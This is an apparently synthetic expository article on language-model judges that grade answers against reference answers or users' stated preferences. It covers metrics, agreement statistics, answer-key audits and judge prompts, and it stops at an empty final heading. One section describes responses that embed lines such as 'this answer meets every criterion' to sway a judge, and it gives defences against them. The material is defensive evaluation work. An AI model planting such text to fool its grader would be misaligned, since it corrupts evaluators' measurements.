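# Using a language model to check answers against a reference answer or a user's stated preferences

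## What the judge is asked to decide

Developers of language models need to know how often their models answer correctly. A short program can mark multiple-choice questions, but free-form answers are harder to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and human graders are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often use a second language model as a judge. The judge reads the question, an answer the evaluator already trusts, and the response under test, then decides whether the response matches the trusted answer in meaning. Researchers use a similar method to check whether a chatbot has respected a user's stated preferences.

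In the basic form of the task, the judge receives a question q, a reference answer r, and a candidate answer c to be checked against r. It returns a verdict v, usually "correct" or "incorrect" and sometimes a score. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, write this as v = LLM(q, r, c) and take correctness to mean agreement with the supplied reference. If the reference for "What is the capital of Australia?" is "Sydney" and the candidate answer is also "Sydney", the right verdict is "correct", even though the capital is Canberra.

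This is a different task from judging whether an answer is true without a reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two formally in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. Let A be the set of all correct answers to q. In reference-free judging, the judge decides whether c belongs to A, which requires knowledge of the subject. In answer matching, the judge decides whether c means the same as r, given q, which may require only recognizing a paraphrase or converting a unit. Judges make fewer mistakes at answer matching.

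The two tasks call for the same verdict only when every correct answer to q means the same as r. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) cites a benchmark question that asks for an example of a government monopoly in the United States. "The United States Postal Service" is correct, but it wasn't on the benchmark's list of accepted answers, so a judge that correctly compared replies with the list would mark it wrong. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions specific enough to have a single correct answer, and lost more than half of their questions. For some tasks, matching is also harder than checking correctness directly. If a question asks for any graph that contains a loop, a program can look for the loop. Deciding whether the candidate graph has the same structure as a reference graph takes more work and isn't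 needed to judge the answer.

### Three things "consistent" can mean

An instruction to check whether c "is consistent with" r could refer to at least three relations between them, which give different verdicts even on ordinary answers. Suppose the question is "When did the Berlin Wall fall?" and the reference is "9 November 1989".

The strictest relation is sameness of meaning, which "November 9th, 1989" satisfies. The usual formal definition uses entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) groups a model's answers by meaning and counts two as the same if and only if each entails the other in the context of the question.

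A looser relation is containment, where one answer gives all the information in the other and perhaps more. Direction matters, since "The evening of 9 November 1989" contains the reference but "1989" leaves part of it out. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) require the candidate to keep all the relevant information in the reference and add nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. Chandak and colleagues gave their judges similar instructions, under which "Labrador" matches the reference "dog", but "dog" would not match the reference "Labrador". *BALAR* (2026), which grades an agent's attempts to find a hidden explanation, accepts containment in either direction, on the ground that a partial match is often a correct answer with minor details left out.

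The loosest relation requires only that the answer not contradict the reference. "Late in the evening" meets this requirement because both can be true, but it doesn't give the date the question asked for. A judge that checks only for contradiction will accept almost any vague or irrelevant truth. The rule in *BALAR* excludes such answers by requiring at least one of the two answers to entail the other.

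| Candidate answer | Same meaning | Contains the reference | Containment either way | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "November 9th, 1989" | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| "the evening of 9 November 1989" | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| "1989" | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| "late in the evening" | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| "9 November 1988" | reject | reject | reject | reject |

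The choice of column can therefore move a model's score by a good deal without any change in its answers.

Researchers disagree most about extra detail. *SAGE-QA* (Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke, 2026) uses a symmetric rule, under which the candidate loses marks for a meaningful addition just as it does for an omission. In one example from Bulian and colleagues, the question is why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference is the single word "location". The candidate adds that the city lies in the border region of several big floral regions. Bulian and colleagues treat that as an improvement on the reference, but the candidate would lose marks for it under a symmetric rule. For testing whether a model can answer questions, the asymmetric rule looks like the better default, although it makes mistakes in long answers easier to miss.

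Under any of these rules, the judge needs to see the question. "Secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" mean different things in general, but they are the same answer to a question about which types of teachers are retiring. The judge that Sekharan and colleagues use for equivalence receives only the references and the candidate, so it cannot take the question into account.

A tool may also fail to apply a clear definition. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested off-the-shelf entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29, where 1 means full agreement. General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a program can compare, made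 the opposite error. They gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and the same answer with its key fact changed.

### Why string comparison failed

For many years evaluators avoided these questions by comparing strings of characters. In the simplest measure, exact match, a program puts the candidate and reference answers into lower case, removes punctuation and articles, and accepts the candidate only if it then matches one of the references exactly.

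Correct answers fail exact match when they paraphrase the reference. In an example Sekharan and colleagues give from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the references are variants of "a round trip through all sites in Milan". The answer "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is correct but scores zero. Such cases are common. Bulian and colleagues asked people to compare references with answers that had failed exact match, and the raters judged 55% of the pairs equivalent.

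The effect persists with recent models. Sekharan and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 85.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.7 by exact match. They then had a 2026 judge, gpt-6-luna, recheck the failed answers and give credit for equivalent meaning. The scores rose to 92.8 and 91.7, which put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead.

Token F1 tries to soften exact match by giving partial credit for shared words. A token here is roughly a word. If the candidate has |c| tokens, the reference has |r|, and they share m, then precision is m/|c|, recall is m/|r|, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

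F1 = 2m / (|c| + |r|)

With several references, the program keeps the highest value. The result runs from 0, for no shared words, to 1.

Word overlap is a poor guide to whether two answers mean the same thing. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, point out that "the early Polish state" gets an F1 of 0 against "Poland", though in their example the two are the same answer. A wrong answer can also get a fairly high score. "9 November 1988" and "9 November 1989" share two of their three tokens, so the wrong date gets an F1 of 4/6, or 0.67. Bulian and colleagues found both kinds of error on SQuAD. "0.5–1.4 m" scores 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same range. "P is not equal to NP" scores 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", which is a claim about a different problem in computer science.

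F1 is also not a scale of correctness. An answer with an F1 of 0.6 is not twice as correct as one with 0.3, and in the ratings that Bulian and colleagues collected, every band of F1 above zero included a sizeable share of answers rated equivalent to the reference. The score depends, too, on how many reference answers the benchmark includes. Luke, one of the question-answering systems in that study, scored 87.3 with a single reference per question and 95.0 with all of them.

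### From learned models to language-model judges

According to Bulian and colleagues, Voorhees and Tice proposed string patterns as an approximation in 2000 and warned at the time that a program can hardly tell whether a difference in wording matters. Bulian and colleagues later collected over 23,000 human ratings and used part of them to train BEM (BERT matching), a version of the small language model BERT that predicts whether two answers to a question are equivalent. On held-out pairs, BEM agreed with the raters about 90% of the time, compared with 83% for token F1 at its best cut-off.

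BEM was trained on short answers copied from a passage, but chatbots write long ones. Kamalloo and colleagues took 301 questions from the benchmark NQ-Open and had people grade the answers of twelve systems. One was InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, which answered without worked examples in its prompt. Its accuracy was 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human grading. The researchers also tried InstructGPT as the judge, giving it the question, the reference and the candidate and asking whether the candidate was correct. Across all twelve systems, exact match had rejected 493 answers that people accepted. BEM still rejected 217 of these, and InstructGPT rejected 149.

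However, the judge accepted 30 of the 47 incorrect InstructGPT answers that contained claims the graders could not trace to any source. As a result, it ranked this version of InstructGPT above a version given worked examples, while the human graders ranked them in the opposite order. Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that nothing could yet replace human evaluation, which was fair for the models of 2022 and early 2023. Two years later, Chandak and colleagues found that recent models, used as judges with a reference, agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. They add that the same experiment would have been far less convincing two years earlier.

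### A user's preference as the standard

Some questions have no reference answer, but the user has stated preferences that a response can be checked against. A stated preference is a like, dislike or constraint that the user has expressed in the conversation or in a profile. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. Suggesting a jazz club would be a preference violation, meaning a recommendation that the preference rules out. The preference still leaves more than one acceptable response, such as a food tour, a river cruise or a day of museums.

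The judge now receives a preference, a question and a response. It checks roughly whether the response contradicts the preference, rather than whether the two mean the same thing, since no good list of things to do in New Orleans means the same as "I don't like jazz". Checking only for contradiction was too weak a test for facts, and it is too weak here as well, because a response that recommends nothing would always pass. Zhao and colleagues therefore also count an unhelpful response as an error.

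The choice of question matters more for preferences than for facts. A chatbot that has forgotten the user's preference about jazz will still pass if the user asks about hiking in Norway, so that pass doesn't show whether it remembered. Zhao and colleagues wrote their questions so that a generic answer would probably break the preference. The judge also has to decide what a preference covers. Two careful people could disagree about whether a brass-band parade counts as jazz, though not about the date the Berlin Wall fell.

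### Errors and agreement

Researchers evaluate a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders on the same answers, treating the human verdicts as the truth. A false rejection is a correct answer that the judge marks wrong, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that it marks correct. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

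The most obvious way to summarize how well a judge matches humans is raw agreement, the percentage of answers on which they give the same verdict. It can be very misleading when most answers deserve the same verdict. If humans mark 90 of 100 answers correct, a judge that accepts all 100 without reading them has 90% raw agreement.

Chance-corrected measures deal with this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach if they marked independently of each other. If P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance, then

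κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

This is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In the example, the humans accept 90% of answers and the judge accepts 100%, so P_e = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. P_o is also 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Scott's pi uses the same formula but computes P_e from the average of the two acceptance rates, here 95%, so P_e = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and pi is about −0.05. Pi is never higher than kappa, and they are equal when the judge and the humans accept answers at the same rate. Chandak and colleagues prefer pi because kappa can rise as the judge's acceptance rate moves away from the humans'.

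Even a chance-corrected figure does not show which way the errors run. All three judges below agree with the human graders on 90 of the same 100 answers:

| Judge | False rejections | False acceptances | Sensitivity | Specificity | Kappa | Accuracy it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 100% |
| Too strict | 10 | 0 | 89% | 100% | 0.62 | 80% |
| Errs both ways | 5 | 5 | 94% | 50% | 0.44 | 90% |

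The true accuracy is 90%. One judge reports exactly this figure because its mistakes cancel out, but it has a lower kappa than the strict judge, whose figure is off by ten percentage points. Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately, and an evaluator needs both to correct a score for the judge's mistakes.

Real judges show the same pattern. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested language-model judges from 2023 and 2024 on trivia questions with reference answers. Some judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers still gave models scores over 10 points away from the human ones. They also tested a simple string-matching rule that accepts an answer if it contains a reference answer. The rule's agreement with the human graders, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.64, yet it ranked the nine models in almost the same order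 as they did. A checker can therefore rank models well and still give a poor estimate of how often each one is right.

Chance correction can also make good graders look bad. Saparina and Lapata asked three people whether each of a model's answers fitted the interpretation the model had attached to it. On one dataset, all three agreed on 81% of the pairs, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two graders, was only 0.30. Over 90% of the verdicts were positive, so most of the agreement was expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when verdicts are this lopsided, was 0.84.

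## Preparing the reference answer

The evidence supports giving a judge a reference answer for most questions, provided that the reference is correct. But good references take expert time to write, and a strong judge may be able to answer correctly without one, so an evaluator must first decide whether to supply one.

### Does the judge need a reference?

Chandak and colleagues tested this in July 2025 by comparing judges with and without a reference answer. They began with MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, because a rule-based checker can supply the true verdicts there. DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the checker rose from a Scott's pi of 0.72 without the reference to 0.98 with it. Qwen3-1.7B, which is roughly 400 times smaller, reached 0.97 with the reference.

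Most subjects have no such checker, so two of the researchers graded answers by hand. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with up to ten options each, and GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 very hard science questions. Four models answered the questions without seeing the options, giving 800 candidate answers on MMLU-Pro and 792 on GPQA-Diamond. The researchers report agreement only for the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders found specific enough and uniquely answerable. With references, even the small Qwen3-4B agreed with the graders almost as well as they agreed with each other. Far larger judges did worse without references, and over 80% of the errors made by DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini were wrong answers accepted as correct. A score from a judge without references is therefore likely to be too high.

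The design somewhat favors matching the reference, because the human graders compared each candidate answer with it. If a reference was wrong, a judge that accepted the true answer was counted as mistaken.

Still, there is good reason to expect matching an answer to a reference to be easier than judging it without one. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when 14 g of nitrogen doubles its volume in an isothermal reversible expansion. The reference is 0 J/K, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated the change for the gas alone and answered 2.89 J/K. A judge with the reference can mark this wrong by comparing 2.89 with 0. Without the reference, it will catch the mistake only if it interprets "total" as including the surroundings, because the derivation is clear and the arithmetic is correct.

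Chandak and colleagues also compared how well models check answers with how well they produce them. They showed models each answer option separately, and counted a success only if the model accepted the right option and rejected all the others. Models succeeded about as often as they answered the question correctly from scratch, though small models succeeded less often.

For some questions, such as the earlier one asking for any graph with a loop, checking the answer directly is easier than matching it to a reference answer. It is also usually better to test code by running it and to judge translations and summaries against a rubric.

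*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examines when a judge needs a reference answer. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with worked reference answers. Each question and answer took about an hour to write and check. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older chatbot benchmark, after correcting its references. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. The researchers set aside the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models, all from 2024, then served as judges.

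The table shows each judge's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa, separately for questions the judge itself had answered correctly and those it had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: expert reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
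| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges were close to chance on questions they couldn't answer. A reference helped everywhere, but it helped most on those questions. (Kappa depends on how many candidate answers are correct, which differs between the two groups of questions, so the useful comparison is between the two columns for the same group.)

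A weak judge with good references also beat a strong judge without them. Over all the questions, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with expert references, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without references and 0.68 with them.

Asking the judge to write its own reference first doesn't solve the problem. On the questions GPT-4o got wrong, its kappa was 0.13 when it judged against its own unchecked answers. Current models could answer many of these questions, so a 2026 judge would probably lose less by working without a reference. The problem remains for new and difficult benchmarks, since they consist largely of questions strong models get wrong.

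A model can draft the references, as long as somebody checks them. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges had a combined kappa of 0.69 when given expert-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's own answers, which people had confirmed. When the researchers edited the expert references to reach a wrong conclusion, kappa fell to 0.21, below the 0.46 the judges reached with no reference. Much of the drop came from judges following their instructions and rejecting correct answers that didn't match the wrong reference. Krumdick and colleagues also report that judges favor their own candidate answers more when they wrote the reference too, so it seems wise to draft references with a model that is neither the judge nor under test.

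### Making sure the question has one answer

A single reference works only if every correct answer means the same thing. Questions written for multiple choice often have correct answers with different meanings once the options are removed. Removing the options is still useful because they can give the answer away. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, and it picked the right option 41% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

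The entropy question still works without its options because its reference is a single number. Another MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components of eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) are missing from bacteria. The reference lists the nuclear membrane, histones, the mitotic spindle, the Golgi apparatus, mitochondria and the endoplasmic reticulum. This may be the best of the ten options, but without them, a correct answer such as "lysosomes and a nucleus" would match almost none of the list.

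Chandak and colleagues removed such questions in two steps. First, DeepSeek-V3 rated each of MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions from 1 to 10 on how answerable it was without the answer options. About 5,500 scored 8 or higher, so this step discarded 54% of the benchmark. Two people then rated a sample of 800 of the remaining questions, balanced across subjects, for specificity and for having a single answer, which left the 493 questions mentioned above. For GPQA-Diamond, the researchers removed only 72 of 198 questions.

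Some subjects lost more questions than others. Questions in engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry often have numerical answers, so more of them passed the first step. The human raters then removed many of the questions in law, psychology and history.

Filtering can change a model's overall score considerably if it removes more questions from some subjects than from others. Suppose a benchmark has 100 physics questions and 100 history questions, and filtering leaves 80 in physics but only 20 in history. If a model scores 90% in physics and 60% in history both before and after filtering, its overall score rises from 75% to 84%. Reporting each subject separately avoids the problem, though 20 questions may be too few to measure performance in history reliably.

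Researchers can rewrite a question that has several correct answers instead of removing it. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, started with 592 such questions. They picked one answer to each question and had GPT-5 add a clue that excluded the rest. Human checkers searched the web to confirm the results. They accepted 497 of the new questions, edited 67 and rejected 28.

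The researchers also tried keeping all the answers and asking for any one of them. For example, they changed a question about the two main factions in the English Civil War to ask for just one of the factions. This was easier, and the checkers rejected only one question.

Benchmarks written for free-form answers have the same problem. *A²Search* (2025) had five models answer questions from seven benchmarks, then automatically checked whether evidence supported the answers that differed from the reference. It found valid alternatives for 7.0% of questions in TriviaQA, 12.7% in Natural Questions and 19.7% in MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps of reasoning. These are rough estimates, because the method misses any alternative that none of the models proposed and the automatic check can approve a wrong one.

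### Writing the reference

The reference answer should specify how to grade borderline cases. Otherwise, the model judging the answers may grade them inconsistently.

Numeric reference answers need a stated tolerance. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, and its grading instructions require a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference is 8,282. The judge rejected an answer of 8,333, which is less than 1% away.

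*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) dropped that instruction and instead included an accepted range in each numerical reference, which for this question is 8,199 to 8,365. It required an exact match for counts up to 50 and for quantities that are exact by nature. It generally allowed a margin of about 1% for numbers between 51 and 10,000, and about 5% for larger ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4.

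The size of a number is an imperfect guide to how much error to allow. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet the accepted range around the reference of 2,111,578 includes a guess of 2.05 million. Where several reliable sources exist, the spread between their figures seems a better basis for the range. Percentage rules are also unsuitable for dates. Chandak and colleagues told their judge to accept numerical answers within 1% of the reference. Read literally, that rule would accept 1975 when the reference is 1989.

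A reference should include units and be exactly as precise as the question requires. Haas and colleagues found questions in SimpleQA that asked for a month and year but had a full date as the reference, and others whose reference was less precise than the question required. If the reference includes a day the question didn't ask for, a strict judge may reject a complete answer.

If the answer is a name, the reference should list its aliases, particularly those a judge might not recognize. Most judges will match "USA" to "the United States", but may not recognize a village's former name or a drug's second brand name. If a question has several different correct answers, the reference should list them all and state whether a candidate answer must include all of them or only one.

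A judge can grade accurately against a long list of valid answers. Goloburda and colleagues gave GPT-5 the full set of valid answers and told it to accept a candidate answer if everything in it belonged to the set. Its verdicts matched a human grader's 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for questions with one answer. An incomplete list will still cause a judge to reject correct answers, as happened with the United States Postal Service question. One way to find missing entries is to check the rejected answers for any that several models gave.

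Reference answers can go out of date. If the reference names last year's officeholder, a judge that follows it will reject an answer that names the current one. According to Chandak and colleagues, SimpleQA's creators asked their question writers to avoid answers that would change over time. When an evaluator needs to ask about a changing fact, the question should specify the date, and the answer key should record the source and when someone last checked it.

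| Question | Bare reference | Prepared reference |
|---|---|---|
| How many UN Volunteers served in 2019? | 8,282 | 8,282 (accept 8,199 to 8,365) |
| How long was the Cape Town Cycle Tour in 1989? | 105 | 105 km (accept 103 to 107 km, or the equivalent in miles) |
| Who wrote "Blowin' in the Wind"? | Bob Dylan | Bob Dylan, also known as Robert Zimmerman |
| Name one main faction in the English Civil War. | Royalists | Any one of: Royalists (Cavaliers); Parliamentarians (Roundheads) |
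| Who is the UK's prime minister? | Keir Starmer | Change the question to "Who was the UK's prime minister on 1 January 2025?", then keep Keir Starmer |

### Checking the answer key

A benchmark's reference answers need an audit even when they were written carefully. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference gives 0 because of a sign error, so a judge that followed it would reject the correct answer, 3.

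If a program generates the references, a single mistake in the program can make many of them wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes a case in RuleArena Tax, a benchmark of tax calculations. The program left out an instruction to replace a negative amount with zero, and restoring it changed 27 of the 300 references.

*ClinicalBench* (2026), which tests question answering over hospital records, had many faulty reference answers. Among other mistakes, its software had confused drugs ordered during a hospital stay with drugs prescribed at discharge. An emergency physician reviewed 241 records and rated only 44% of the references fully correct. Reference errors caused 63% of the automatic grader's false rejections, so correcting the references would have helped much more than improving the grader.

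A candidate answer may disagree with the key for other reasons. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading faults, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00". Auditors should record which kind of fault they find, because correcting the key won't fix an ambiguous question.

It is easiest to find and fix errors before a benchmark is released. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write a full solution to each of their questions, although the models under test never saw it and the judges didn't use it. In several cases, writing the solution exposed a mistake, and the contributor corrected the answer. Before its release, *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a benchmark on Islamic scholarship, ran models on the draft and sent suspicious questions back to experts. Their corrections included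 78 revised references, 82 reworded questions and 58 changes to scoring rules or lists of accepted answers.

The most promising place to look for errors in a finished benchmark's answer key is among the questions where models agree with each other but not with the key. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. GPT-5.4 then checked the flagged questions against official sources and found that the key was wrong for 23.8% of them. Models often share misconceptions, so their agreement justifies checking a reference answer but not changing it.

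Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, improve on this by taking account of how strong each model is. They adapt a statistical method from educational testing, in which the probability that a model's answer matches the key is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. A very weak model therefore matches the key with probability c, and a very strong one with probability d.

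For a sound question, d should be close to 1. If the answer key is wrong, strong models tend to find the true answer, so they match the key less often than weak models do. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, with d fixed at 1 and at 0. When d is 0, the formula becomes P = c · (1 − σ(a(θ − b))), which falls as ability rises. They flag the question if this falling curve fits the models' answers better than the rising curve for d = 1.

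They applied the test to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Of the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong key, excluding questions with no objectively best answer. GPT-5.4 determined which keys were wrong by weighing the assessments of several strong models, so the figure depends partly on models' judgment. A much simpler method, ranking questions by how many of the ten best models gave a different answer from the key, reached 91.5% and would be good enough for most evaluators. Some of the errors came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and had passed unchanged into newer benchmarks built from it.

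All these methods can miss errors. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, audits 15 Arabic benchmark sets but examines only questions that at least one strong model got wrong. As it notes, this cannot reveal a defect in a question where every model's answer matches the reference answer. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tests automatic signals on 373 questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed. Each signal caught only two to four of the nine. An audit should therefore also include a random sample of questions that these methods did not flag.

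Each suspicious reference answer then needs a careful review. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 medical questions without seeing how other models had answered them. It chose its own answer first, then rated the reference answer as correct, correct but with an equally good alternative, ambiguous, wrong or outdated. A second reviewer, told to defend the reference answers, upheld 125 of Claude's 136 objections. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Because the reviewers were models, it would be sensible to have a clinician confirm the objections before anyone changes the reference answers.

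The share of faulty references varies widely between audits, partly because the auditors chose their questions differently.

| Audit | What the auditors checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Krumdick and colleagues | All 40 MT-Bench mathematics and reasoning references | 37.5% wrong or badly reasoned |
| *ClinicalBench* | 241 records, reviewed by one physician | 29.5% wrong, 19.5% in need of revision |
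| *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* | 300 tax references, for one program error | 9% changed |
| Haas and colleagues | 1,218 SimpleQA questions, selected partly for difficulty | 12% removed as ambiguous or in conflict with sources |
| *From Small to Large* | 612 medical questions, mostly ones that divided or defeated the models | 20% faulty |
| *IslamicTurathBench* | A whole benchmark, screened with models before release | 3.2% corrected |

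The figures from SimpleQA and the medical questions probably overstate the error rates of the full benchmarks, because wrong references are more common among questions that models fail. The 3.2% for *IslamicTurathBench* may be too low, because experts reviewed only the questions that the screening picked out.

Wrong references also limit the score a model can earn by answering correctly. The *Jais 3* team cites an estimate that errors in the key of ArabicMMLU, an Arabic exam benchmark, limit the achievable score to about 96%. A model that scores higher must match some of the errors, which suggests that it may have seen the key. Land and Bikel found a possible case of this among reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. One model agreed with 78% of the wrong keys that Land and Bikel had detected, while similar models agreed with 38%.

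## Writing the judge's instructions

Even with a sound reference answer, a judge needs instructions for grading candidate answers that are vague, hedged or only partly right. Evaluators have written different rules for these cases.

Most comparison prompts first describe the judge's job and what it should compare and ignore. They then set tolerances for numbers, dates and names, give rules for extra, missing and hedged content, and end with worked examples and an output format. One of the most detailed public prompts is the SimpleQA grader, which OpenAI wrote and Meta copied into its Llama Stack software.

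### The judge's job

OpenAI starts by telling the SimpleQA judge to look at a question, a "gold target" (the reference) and a "predicted answer" (the candidate), and to assign a grade. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of language-teaching tasks, describe their judge as an expert evaluator in second-language education. Calling the judge an expert probably matters less than defining its job narrowly, because a judge told only to grade an answer may solve the problem itself and grade against its own solution. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, is told not to solve the problem or argue for any answer other than the reference.

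The judge must also distinguish its instructions from the text it grades, because a response may contain a line such as "this answer meets every criterion". Promptfoo's *LLM as a Judge*, a guide from a company that makes testing software, recommends labeling the candidate answer as untrusted and telling the judge to ignore any instructions inside it.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, has a stronger safeguard. According to UK AISI's *Model Grading*, the default prompts put the question, the reference and the response between markers that contain a random code. The prompts instruct the judge to treat any marker without the code as part of the text. Inspect creates the code after the model under test has answered, so the model can't forge a valid marker. One drawback is that the evaluator can't reuse stored verdicts, because every grading prompt is different.

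### What to compare and what to ignore

A judge can compare the reference with the whole response or only with its final answer. The judge for Humanity's Last Exam uses only the final answer. It first copies out that answer, or writes "None" if it can't find one. It then explains any meaningful difference from the reference before answering yes or no.

Extracting the answer helps when a response includes a lot of working. If the reference is 12 and a response reaches 12 halfway through but concludes with 15, a judge that only looks for 12 somewhere in the text will wrongly accept it. Goloburda and colleagues guard against this with one line telling GPT-5 to focus on the final answer and ignore the explanation.

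The drawback is that errors elsewhere in the response no longer count. That is usually acceptable in a quiz, but a medical response can name the right drug and then recommend a dangerous dose. For medical questions, the judge should read the whole response, and the reference should include the dose, because a judge can't check a claim against a fact the reference leaves out.

The instructions then list the differences that don't matter. OpenAI tells the SimpleQA judge to ignore capitalization, punctuation, grammar and order. The judge should also accept an answer that leaves out details obvious from the question. For example, if the question asks for a city and the reference is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough.

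These rules suit trivia better than some other subjects. Order matters if the question asks for the steps of a procedure. Capital letters matter in chemistry, where Co is cobalt and CO is carbon monoxide.

### Numbers, dates and names

Under SimpleQA's rule on significant figures, a numerical answer is correct if it rounds to the reference. If the reference is 120k, then 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. "More than 50k" counts as not attempted, because it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference. Humanity's Last Exam instead allows a small margin of error on numerical problems and lets the judge decide what counts as small. Writing an accepted range into the reference, as SimpleQA Verified does, removes the need for either rule.

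Neither grader has a rule for dates, and a numerical margin doesn't suit dates. A better rule is to ignore the date's format but require every part the question asks for to match the reference.

For names, OpenAI accepts misspellings that clearly refer to the same person, so "Hyoong Won Choong" matches "Hyung Won Chung". It also accepts "Michelle" as the name of Barack Obama's wife, because the surname is obvious. The judge needs some limit on this leniency, because "George Bush" would not be enough to answer a question about which of the two presidents of that name took office in 2001.

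### Extra, missing and hedged content

Under the SimpleQA rules, a correct answer must contain the important information in the reference and must not contradict it. It may include extra detail, and it may hedge as long as it settles on the right facts. One of OpenAI's examples of a correct answer names both of Obama's daughters and adds that the speaker isn't sure and would have to check.

An answer that offers several alternatives counts as incorrect, even if one of them is right. Goloburda and colleagues apply the same rule to "X or Y" answers to questions with a single answer. Without this rule, a model could raise its score by listing every plausible answer.

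OpenAI's treatment of missing information is harder to follow. If a model answers only "Malia" when asked for the names of Obama's children, the grade is "incorrect". If it answers that one of them is Malia but it isn't sure about the other, the grade is "not attempted". It makes sense to treat these differently because the second model said it was unsure, but the prompt never gives that reason. It defines an incorrect answer as one that contradicts the reference, which "Malia" doesn't do, so the judge has to infer the real rule from the examples.

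General rules can't cover every question, so Promptfoo suggests adding a short grading note to each one, listing what an answer must include, which alternatives are acceptable and what it must not include. In its example, an answer to a question about deleting all the tables in a database schema must explain how to list and delete them. Deleting the whole schema is also acceptable if the answer warns about data loss, but an answer that confuses tables with views fails.

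When a question is too vague to answer, the right response is to ask what the user meant. Goloburda and colleagues gave GPT-5 a separate prompt to label responses to such questions as either asking for clarification or committing to an answer. A response that does both counts as committing to an answer. A person also labeled a sample of the responses, and GPT-5's labels matched the person's every time.

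### Worked examples and output format

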